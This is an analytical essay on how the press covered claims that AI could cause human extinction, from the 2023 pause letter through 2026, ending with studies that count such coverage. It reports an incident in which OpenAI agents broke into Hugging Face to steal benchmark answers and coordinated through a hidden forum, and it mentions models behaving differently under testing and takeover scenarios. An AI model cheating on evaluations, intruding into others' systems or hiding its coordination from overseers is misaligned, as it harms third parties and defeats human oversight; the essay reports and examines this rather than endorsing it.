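Weiss-Blatt accused Harris and Yudkowsky of "panic-as-a-business", meaning that they sold fear for a living. Both worked for organisations devoted to the dangers of technology, but that doesn't show that they were insincere. The same reasoning would count against Weiss-Blatt, who later published a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

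The article ends with a checklist for spotting an "AI doomer", whose signs include making up fake scenarios, having no evidence for them, consuming too much science fiction and asking for support. Its author found that Harris and Yudkowsky met every criterion and that Marcus did not. But the checklist assumes the scenarios are fake without examining them, and she gave no evidence about what either man read or watched.

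She had a stronger case when she criticized the pause letter for relying on rhetorical questions and not weighing the downsides of a pause. She also reported that Musk's foundation had supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros for 2021. Her own later articles show that this account was incomplete, because the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars that year.

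Shortly before the "Playbook" she had compiled a more systematic guide to ten "media frames", the standard ways journalists present AI, ordered from most favourable to most hostile. Its main idea is that people who exaggerate what AI can do and people who fear those exaggerated powers help each other. The Reuters Institute's finding about British coverage before ChatGPT supports this, but a list of frames cannot show how often journalists use each one.

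In Freethink, she faults coverage for offering only utopia or apocalypse, describing software as if it had human motives, favouring the loudest pundits and leaving out where the warnings come from. The origins she has in mind are mostly effective altruism and the rationality movement, a community that grew up around the online forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays.

She has good evidence that these groups mattered. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. She wants reporters to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Reporters could usefully ask the same questions of an investor who predicts that AI will make everyone rich.

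Her evidence about readers is anecdotal. Besides Roose's conversation with Bing, she cites the investor Ian Hogarth, who said that his April 2023 essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Such examples show that alarming stories can attract many readers, but not that editors published them for that reason.

The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed gave several other explanations. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, thought the long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica came closest to Weiss-Blatt's view, saying a lifetime of science fiction had primed people to expect an AI takeover.

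### Why editors thought it was news

A week after the extinction statement, Columbia Journalism Review asked John Mecklin of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how his magazine had covered it. Mecklin said its article simply reported the statement and the differing views of AI's dangers, including the suspicion that talk of future threats was meant to distract from present ones. He hoped the warnings would push governments to start managing AI in general. He also said experts disagreed sharply about whether or when superintelligence would exist.

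The journalists who introduced the interview took the argument further. They reasoned that if experts are debating whether AI threatens humanity's existence, AI is an existential question, and the press may have to get used to covering it as one.

This is a good reason to report the dispute. When scientists as eminent as Hinton and Yann LeCun publicly contradict each other about human survival, a newspaper that ignored them would be failing its readers. But this supports reporting both scientists and explaining why they disagree more than it supports giving a whole cover to one side's conclusion, even with a question mark underneath.

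The *Bulletin* had kept AI in proportion. In 2020 Mecklin said about 40% of its coverage was on nuclear weapons and 40% on climate change. AI belonged to a third area, "disruptive technologies", which the magazine treated mainly as making the other two threats worse. But in May 2023 the magazine's chief executive co-wrote an article that Newsweek headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

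### A quieter 2024

*2024*, Weiss-Blatt's review of the year for Techdirt, says that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down". Her evidence was a political backlash against AI regulation rather than a count of articles, and one reader commented that the panic was, if anything, higher than before.

Once the warnings were familiar, magazines began to write about the people who gave them. In the New Yorker, *O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024) describes Katja Grace's apartment in Berkeley, with its powerful air purifiers and pantry of long-lasting food. It presents the dispute as one between people who want to build AI faster and people who want to stop building it.

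The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) described Hinton as a public authority on AI threats since he left Google. When students asked him whether safeguards would work, he answered, "My advice is to be seventy-six." Articles like this made the advocates easier to understand as people, though personal details, such as whether someone stockpiles food, are not evidence for or against their beliefs.

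Advocates may also have changed their vocabulary. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt says they moved from talking about "human extinction" to "national security" and "dual-use" technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. If she is right, a search for the word "extinction" would make the drop in coverage look larger than it was.

### Two publications in 2025

The subject returned in April 2025 with "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone, while in the other people slow down in time to keep control.

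The forecast suited journalists because it had characters, dates and a plot. Unlike the extinction statement, it also made predictions that people could later check. The New York Times covered it and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of a research institute in Seattle, who said the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. The book argues for the claim in its title, without the way out that "AI 2027" had left open. The Guardian's reviewer took the book seriously and found its argument clear, even if its conclusion was hard to accept. New Scientist's reviewer called the case superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

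Some sceptical journalists had begun to change their views. In 2023, Matteo Wong of the Atlantic called AI doomerism a decoy. The magazine introduced his August 2025 article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, by saying that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming more panicked "and harder to dismiss".

El Louadi (2025) published a longer academic reply, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, in November. He took the argument common to both works, that AI will improve itself explosively, become superintelligent and turn out lethally misaligned, and compared each step with what had happened between 2023 and 2025. He found no case of sustained self-improvement. He wrote that gains in experiments attempting it levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers had originated every major design advance.

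He was right to ask for evidence, but some of his own is weak. For example, he pointed out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as systems approach it, even if the systems are still improving at other things.

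El Louadi also sorted risks into "observable" and "speculative", and counted the 300 million jobs that AI might put at risk as observable, though that figure is also a forecast. He wrote as if both works treated catastrophe as almost certain, which fits the book much better than the scenario, which has two endings. His central point, that nobody had yet seen AI improve itself without people in charge, was a reasonable summary of 2025, but it became less reassuring during 2026 as AI did more of AI research.

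### The first half of 2026

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed it, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter. In March 2026, the institute presented another declaration, which was mainly about AI replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

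Press coverage was changing in a similar way. Time's big AI story that month, "The People vs. AI", was about a bipartisan grassroots movement in America to rein in the industry. A documentary about extinction risk, *The AI Doc*, reached cinemas the same month. In 2023 most of the people warning in print had been scientists, executives and professional campaigners, but by the spring of 2026 reporters could also write about voters and local organisers, many of whom had more immediate concerns than human extinction.

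Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was using to evaluate them. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Unlike most earlier news about AI risk, this story concerned something AI systems had done, and outsiders could investigate it.

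The break-in also changed who was asking for restraint. In March 2023, Perrigo found no OpenAI employees among the names on the pause letter. At the end of July 2026, Fortune reported that the laboratories themselves wanted the American government to set neutral rules that could verify a slowdown and bind every company at once, because none could credibly slow down alone.

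## What happened in the press in September 2026?

The press repeatedly mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face in September 2026, and later accounts added detail to what OpenAI had disclosed in July. Centrum.cz's *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo*, a Czech explainer, put the number of agents at more than a thousand. OpenAI had mistakenly given them a task they could not complete. To coordinate their work, they opened a secret forum in shared storage and exchanged over 70,000 messages.

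Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. When CNN later asked Dario Amodei about the breach, he said that developers had included training exercises that "encourage the models to hack out, by mistake", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. It is reassuring that developers can remove a bad exercise, but less so that they found out what they had taught the models only when they looked back.

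The week of the resignation began with a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On Sunday 6 September, he wrote on his blog that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of rapidly growing machine intelligence. He called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

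### The resignation

That evening, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) writes that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the posts, and interprets the timing as an ordinary press embargo.

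Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed the same fear in private. RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) printed most of his thread, including his prediction of superhuman systems that "can hack anything" and acquire real power. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

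In his thread, Coxon claimed both that people in the laboratories fear extinction and that AI really could cause it. He had spent about three years inside the two companies and could testify to what colleagues thought, but he offered very little support for the second claim. The thread contained no documents, no probability and no account of how everyone would die. Two days later, Gary Marcus made much the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his claims, while others lay outside his expertise, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between the two.

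### Wednesday and Thursday

People still working at Anthropic quickly confirmed Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to prevent misalignment in superintelligence. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

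Some of the early reporting was careful. On the morning of 9 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake, and that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate. But she slightly overstated Hubinger's view. He had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan, which her article reported as "not on a path to finding one".

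That day Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, asked Geoffrey Hinton about the 10% figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The programme's post on X left out this doubt and quoted Derbyshire's restatement of the figure, Hinton's "Yes" and her reply, "Wow… oh my God."

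Derbyshire followed that stunned exclamation by asking Hinton how AI could kill us all, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), so Philip Ball is wrong to say in Prospect that she could respond only with the exclamation. Hinton said there were so many ways that it was not worth speculating. She said she did want to know and asked for one example. He mentioned chaos caused just by talking to people, biological and computer viruses, and cyberattacks. Derbyshire had asked the right question twice, but the answer was still thin because it listed weapons without explaining how any of them would kill everyone rather than a great many people.

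Coxon appeared on CNN the same day with the presenter Anderson Cooper. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up his message as saying that people need not worry yet about AI wiping out the world. According to Ball, when CNN asked for a scenario that could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to OpenAI's hacking incident. Ball thinks CNN should then have asked whether that was all he had. The complaint is fair, because although the breach is evidence that agents can break instructions and work together, Coxon did not supply the many steps between stealing test answers and killing eight billion people.

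Coxon did no better on Thursday in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. He compared that prospect to *Terminator*, said that people were already connecting ChatGPT to their light bulbs, and asked the audience to imagine an AI that refused to turn on the light. He also raised the possibility of bioweapons. CBS made clear that he considered present systems safe for everyday use, and it printed Anthropic's reply that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

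Coxon had not said how AI might kill everyone, so others tried to. The Czech explainer offered several routes, including disinformation that sets people against each other and a system that is told to cool the planet and does so by causing a nuclear winter. It quoted the campaigner Andrea Miotti, but also an objection from Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who thinks a truly clever AI would realise that it depended on people for energy, materials and data. Centrum.cz also told readers that they could not treat Coxon's words as mere speculation, because he had spent years at the leading companies. That experience made him a good witness to opinion inside those companies, but not an authority on nuclear weapons.

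### Who Coxon was

Most of what the public knows about Coxon's finances comes from an interview he gave to Axios on 9 September. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees' shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills also reported that he still held shares in OpenAI, though the headline mentioned only what he had given up.

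Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in the future. Many outlets called him a "whistleblower", but the word doesn't fit him well because he had disclosed what his colleagues thought rather than something his employer had done.

Other outlets presented guesses as facts when they retold the story. Mills had written that researchers who resigned from other laboratories over safety left "presumably after their stock vested". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reported that most of them had "cashed out their stock first".

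Coxon's critics were careless too. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, though possibly a few months. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario but defended Coxon against "lies" about his time there, which Marcus thought might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also dismissed a thread that, without real evidence, called Coxon a Democratic operative. It remains unclear exactly how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He says four months, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two.

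Coxon's short stay at Anthropic and his OpenAI shares matter less than both sides seemed to think. The short stay weakens him as a witness to life at Anthropic, but Hubinger and Marks still worked there and backed his account. The shares give him a financial interest in OpenAI's success, but he was calling for measures that might slow the company down.

### Amodei agrees, up to a point

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words that called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that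 governments then seek a global arrangement that includes authoritarian states. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

The next day Amodei told Cooper, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Cooper asked him for a probability, but he declined to give one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said a single number made the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depended on what companies and governments chose to do. The objection is reasonable, though Amodei had helped popularize such numbers with his own estimate of 25%.

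Amodei also told Cooper that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and "wasn't calling out to us". International Business Times reported that Amodei had "noted" this, but Coxon's opening post said that neither company was acting responsibly. Reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon, who had quit, were accurate about the problem but misleading about the remedy. Coxon had raised a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei's essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as the blogger paddo pointed out.

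Amodei's most vivid prediction was of a disaster from which people could recover, not of extinction. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This prediction appeared in the same stories as the 10% figure.

### How 10% in a decade became 10% by 2030

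The best-known number of the month was soon reported with the wrong source and the wrong date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked why anyone would invest in a pension with a more than 10% chance of everybody dying by the next World Cup. It credited the forecast to the "whistleblower", but Coxon's thread mentioned the end of the decade without giving a number. The number came from Hubinger, who had applied it to the next ten years. The newspaper combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability, which shortened the period from ten years to less than four.

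Two days earlier, in the same paper, O'Connell (2026) had also attributed the 10% figure to Coxon in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, adding that Amodei publicly agreed with the assessment. O'Connell was criticising the coverage. He described the international media as whipping itself into a sweat, and quoted a New York Times headline about how humans were supposed to process the possible end of humanity. He also disclosed a financial interest, which few others did. Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors over its use of their books.

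The pension article covered forecasting better than it attributed individual forecasts. It included an interview with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, and two estimates from 2023. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 people with strong forecasting records and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Véliz concludes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". The two groups were predicting different outcomes by different dates, which explains some of the gap but can hardly explain all of it.

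### Testing the critics

The main reports don't support Bode's charge that the press described software as sentient. CBS reported Coxon's view that present systems were safe, and NDTV told readers that the worry was not that AI would suddenly "wake up". Bode may have been thinking of remarks such as Coxon's to Axios that today's models "know when they're being tested". That remark describes a change in behaviour under testing, but a reader could easily take it as a claim of sentience, and the *Terminator* comparison probably made that misreading more likely.

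Bode makes a stronger point when he says that Coxon provided no evidence that the danger was real. He also emphasizes an appearance on Fox News near the end of the cycle, in which Coxon said that Donald Trump could make "a good solid deal with China" and agreed with Trump that warnings of climate doom were overplayed. Bode thinks this suggests that Coxon is an unreliable narrator. It is a reason to doubt how well Coxon weighs scientific evidence, but not to doubt his account of what his colleagues believed, which they had confirmed themselves.

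Amodei's essay appeared four days after a researcher accused his company of gambling with people's lives, in a post that passed 115 million views within a day or so. Lennard found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, but the post is a more obvious explanation for when Amodei's essay appeared. She may still be right that the warnings suited the executives, but she does not show that they planned it that way.

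TechCentral.ie suggested comparing what the companies asked for with what they did as a better test. Reporters can check this without guessing at anyone's motives. A couple of weeks earlier, Musk and Altman had taken part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers, where the American government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. Anthropic had refused to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

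Marcus harshly criticized the advocates as well as the companies. He argued that investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all, but he gave no figures. Lennard noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings. This was the only market evidence either of them mentioned, and it counts against Marcus's claim, though a few days of trading can't settle a claim about the past decade.

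The language of the story also drew criticism. Ball observed that a report OpenAI had commissioned on the breach described agents running "workstreams" and "R&D projects" and called some of them "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich complained to him that this vocabulary did not hold the corporations themselves to any norms or ethics.

The big television interviews support Emily Bender's complaint that newsrooms favour industry insiders. *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton, while CNN and CBS spoke to both Coxon and Amodei, and all three men had built AI for a living. Sceptics appeared more often in columns, magazines and newsletters. Some smaller outlets deliberately sought balance. Zeteo, a news site, published an essay by Nate Soares on one day and a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx on the next. Marx wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the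 World* that Coxon's warning sounded like the plot of a science-fiction film.

Persuasion also paired a worried essay with a sceptical interview. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk pressed Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, about the Hugging Face agents, which had escaped a controlled environment and coordinated with one another. Kaplan likened the risk of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens might land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

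Hugh Linehan's milder complaint, that the coverage gave people too few answers, fits the record better than Bode's. Interviewers did ask how AI could kill everyone, but they got very little in response, and the press kept covering the story anyway.

### Why it was still news

Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post reached 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views. Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, in which current staff agreed with Coxon.

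That is probably part of the explanation, but Leike's message was about priorities, while Coxon's was about everybody dying. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that posts like Coxon's and Hubinger's always get huge coverage because they tap into "our very primal fears".

Editors had good reason to run the story. Hubinger leads alignment science at one of the world's most advanced AI companies, and he said publicly that the company had no plan yet for a danger he thought might kill everyone. Even if he is badly wrong, it is important that someone in his job believes this. Unlike the signatories of 2023, the people warning in 2026 could also point to a break-in that had happened.

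Their agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because people who work together, read the same arguments and watch the same systems can share a mistake. Talking Points Memo mocked researchers who introduced themselves by their probability estimates, as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy", with no apparent method for choosing a number. But it also suggested that readers could accept a narrower claim from good-faith insiders, that developers are rapidly advancing a technology that often does things they did not intend. The Hugging Face breach directly supports this narrower claim.

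### What came of it

On 24 September Bode said that nothing had changed and that nobody was really slowing down. No new law had passed, but some politicians had reacted. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, though he had started on it before Coxon resigned. Amodei had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, the first of his three measures, without waiting for other companies. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, since Pachocki had called for a slowdown two days before him.

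A few days after Amodei's essay, a former employee of Google DeepMind wrote on X that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. Hinton later compared the Hugging Face breach to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he predicted that something more like Chernobyl would follow in 2026 or 2027, such as a massive power failure or a week in which the financial system stops working. He thought people could recover from such an event and that it might finally make them pay attention.

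Coxon stayed in the news, sometimes to his disadvantage. At Stanford in November, a professor asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares if he thought the company was endangering everyone. He agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he also said he was unsure whether he had been right to leave Anthropic, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. After several days of ridicule online, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

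On 19 November Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that can build their own successors. Anthropic had just made a record-setting stock market debut. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and at $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Coxon said that slowing the companies down was now "a political problem" rather than a technical one.

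## How much of the coverage is about extinction, and who is quoted?

Since ChatGPT's launch, several teams have measured extinction's share of AI news, or something close to it. Their figures range from about 3% to 37%, mainly because they counted different things. When Hiltzik complained in September 2026 that hardly a news website or cable show had passed up the extinction story, he meant the number of outlets that ran it, which can be high even when the share is low. Every outlet could run the story once and still give nearly all its AI coverage to other subjects.

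### How researchers count news

Ryazanov and colleagues did a content analysis of news from the months around ChatGPT's launch. They started with the 25 news sites with the most traffic and dropped those that require a subscription. That left 18, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and five Indian sites, but not the New York Times or the Washington Post.

The team then searched each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" over the year to 31 May 2023, and retrieved 15,539 articles. They removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that did not mention AI in the main text, which left 5,846. Search terms can make a count too high or too low. A search for "extinction" includes articles that use the word once in passing, and misses articles that describe a machine wiping out humanity without using the word.

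Researchers also need a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. If people do the coding, at least two of them should code the same material separately, so that the team can see how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters coders when one category is very common, since two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

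kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders on the Ryazanov team each read 400 sentences that contained language about danger and decided whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it, or neither. For sentences published after ChatGPT's launch, they agreed 81.5% of the time. But both had labelled AI the source of the danger in about two-thirds of those sentences, so two people guessing at the same rates would have agreed 49% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was therefore only 0.64. For sentences from before the launch, the coders agreed slightly less often, 78.5% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.68, because guessing would have produced only 34% agreement.

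The same coders agreed less often, only 60–65% of the time, on whether sentences described AI in human terms. The coder with a computer science background more often saw ordinary technical language where the other, a social scientist, saw language that treated a machine as a person.

High agreement shows that coders understood the rules in the same way, but the categories may still not suit the question. The choice of categories matters a great deal when measuring coverage of extinction.

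### Danger in the news after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues searched 49,120 sentences about AI for talk of danger, using software that tags the kinds of situation a sentence's words evoke. The word "warning", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are much narrower than the framing of a whole story. The researchers picked 19 frames connected with danger, including risk, fear, killing, weapons and theft.

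The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards. Danger frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the frames that the software tagged. That is an increase of about a quarter, but only about four extra frames in every thousand.

A general news reader would have noticed a much bigger change, because the 18 sites went from an average of 132 articles about AI a month to 842. Given the shares above, about 50 articles a month contained some danger language before the launch and about 377 did afterwards. Most of that sevenfold increase came from growth in AI news rather than from a darker tone.

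Even the modest rise in the shares needs some caution. Articles published after the launch mentioned AI 11.8 times on average, up from 8.8, so each had more chances to contain a danger frame. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, so the comparison was partly between different publishers.

The frames also can't show what the danger was or whether AI caused it. An article about software that catches fraudsters, for example, contains danger language. So the two coders recorded which danger each of their 400 sentences referred to, with 200 from each half of the year. The table gives the number of sentences in which each coder thought AI was the source of danger.

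| Danger | Before launch, coder 1 | Before launch, coder 2 | After launch, coder 1 | After launch, coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential danger to humanity | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| Lost jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |

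After ChatGPT's launch, sentences about existential danger rose from about 11% of the sample to about 17%, though with only 200 sentences from each period, some of that rise could be chance. Sentences about other dangers grew faster, so existential danger fell from a third of the sentences in which AI was the threat to about a quarter. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT turned news about AI's dangers into news about extinction.

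Nearly half of the sentences that presented AI as a threat after the launch referred to "risks" or "dangers" without making clear what they were. This was the biggest category, and it is awkward for both critics and defenders of the coverage. A reader who had just seen a picture of the Terminator might have thought of killer robots, while another might have thought of email scams.

The study ends a day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so it covers the pause letter and Hinton's resignation but almost none of the reaction to the statement. AGI appeared in about 1.9% of articles both in the six months before ChatGPT's launch (15 articles) and in the six months after (100 articles).

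### Sorting reports of harm

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a much longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI and related technologies from 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported negative effects and summarise each effect in a sentence.

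Of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk. The share was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America. Since British outlets supplied about two-thirds of the European articles, the European figure mostly reflects British coverage. Half of all the articles mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or deception in elections, and a third mentioned legal problems or violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 1.9% mentioned damage to the environment. An article could count in several categories.

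These percentages are shares of only the articles that reported harm. The 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything the researchers collected. Critics of the coverage could accurately cite the larger percentage, and defenders the smaller one.

Even 7.2% is probably a little high. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o identified 95% of the summaries they had coded as existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it labeled existential belonged in other categories.

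The prompt printed in the paper also mistakenly defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which looks like wording copied from the category for ethical problems. The model still found nearly all the real cases, so it was presumably relying on the category's name.

Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental damage more often, in 2.4% of their articles about harm compared with 0.7%.

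The same three researchers published a second study that year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It used the same news database and period but covered only six countries. It also used different categories, taken from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of AI risks that combines 56 earlier lists. At the level the study reports, extinction has no category of its own and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of American articles about harm and 21.4% of Israeli ones.

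That category also covers ordinary weaknesses, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about these weaknesses, while right-leaning ones focused on loss of control and the end of humanity. Quoting the 20% as extinction's share of the coverage would give a figure roughly three times the North American one from the first study.

### Opinion pages and headlines

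Much of the attention that extinction received in 2023 came from opinion essays, which most counts combine with other coverage. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024) studied only opinion pieces. They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Eleven of these argued about long-term risk and 31 about short-term risk. The other 32 had no central argument about risk, though they could mention it in passing.

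Long-term risk was the subject of 15% of the pieces, a higher share than in the news counts. But the category included hypothetical dangers of any kind as well as threats to humanity's existence, so the share about extinction may be lower. After ChatGPT's launch, pieces about short-term risk increased more than pieces about long-term risk.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people who worked in industry wrote the other three, some jointly with academics. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, so one persistent contributor could noticeably change the national debate. No politician, campaign group or academic computer scientist wrote any of them. The academic computer scientists wrote mostly about short-term risk, and the study can't show whether they weren't interested in writing about extinction or whether editors turned their essays down.

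This study is weaker on method than the others. The three coders divided the texts among themselves, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between them. One of the researchers had co-written two of the texts, including one whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She disclosed this, and her colleagues coded both texts.

Headlines give a more alarming impression than articles do. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied 671 British headlines about AI and ChatGPT from the first five months of 2023. According to Horváthová's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), the largest group, 248 headlines (37%), fell under a theme Roe and Perkins called "impending danger". Nielsen quotes their conclusion that the headlines swung between AI's promise for solving social problems and warnings of imminent danger.

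The 37% isn't comparable with the 7.2%, because "impending danger" can include dangers other than extinction. But many people see a headline without opening the article, so counting headlines may better reflect what the public takes in. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, also uses headlines. It builds an index of "AI anxiety" from European and American newspapers, based on how far they present AI as opaque and independent of humans. The index measures mood, so a story can score highly without mentioning human deaths.

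### Who gets quoted

Horváthová studied extinction stories specifically in her London School of Economics dissertation. She searched a database of British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's launch and found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers, an average of about one per newspaper per month. They were most frequent in May 2023. Most mentioned extinction only in passing, and her definition was broad enough to include autonomous weapons.

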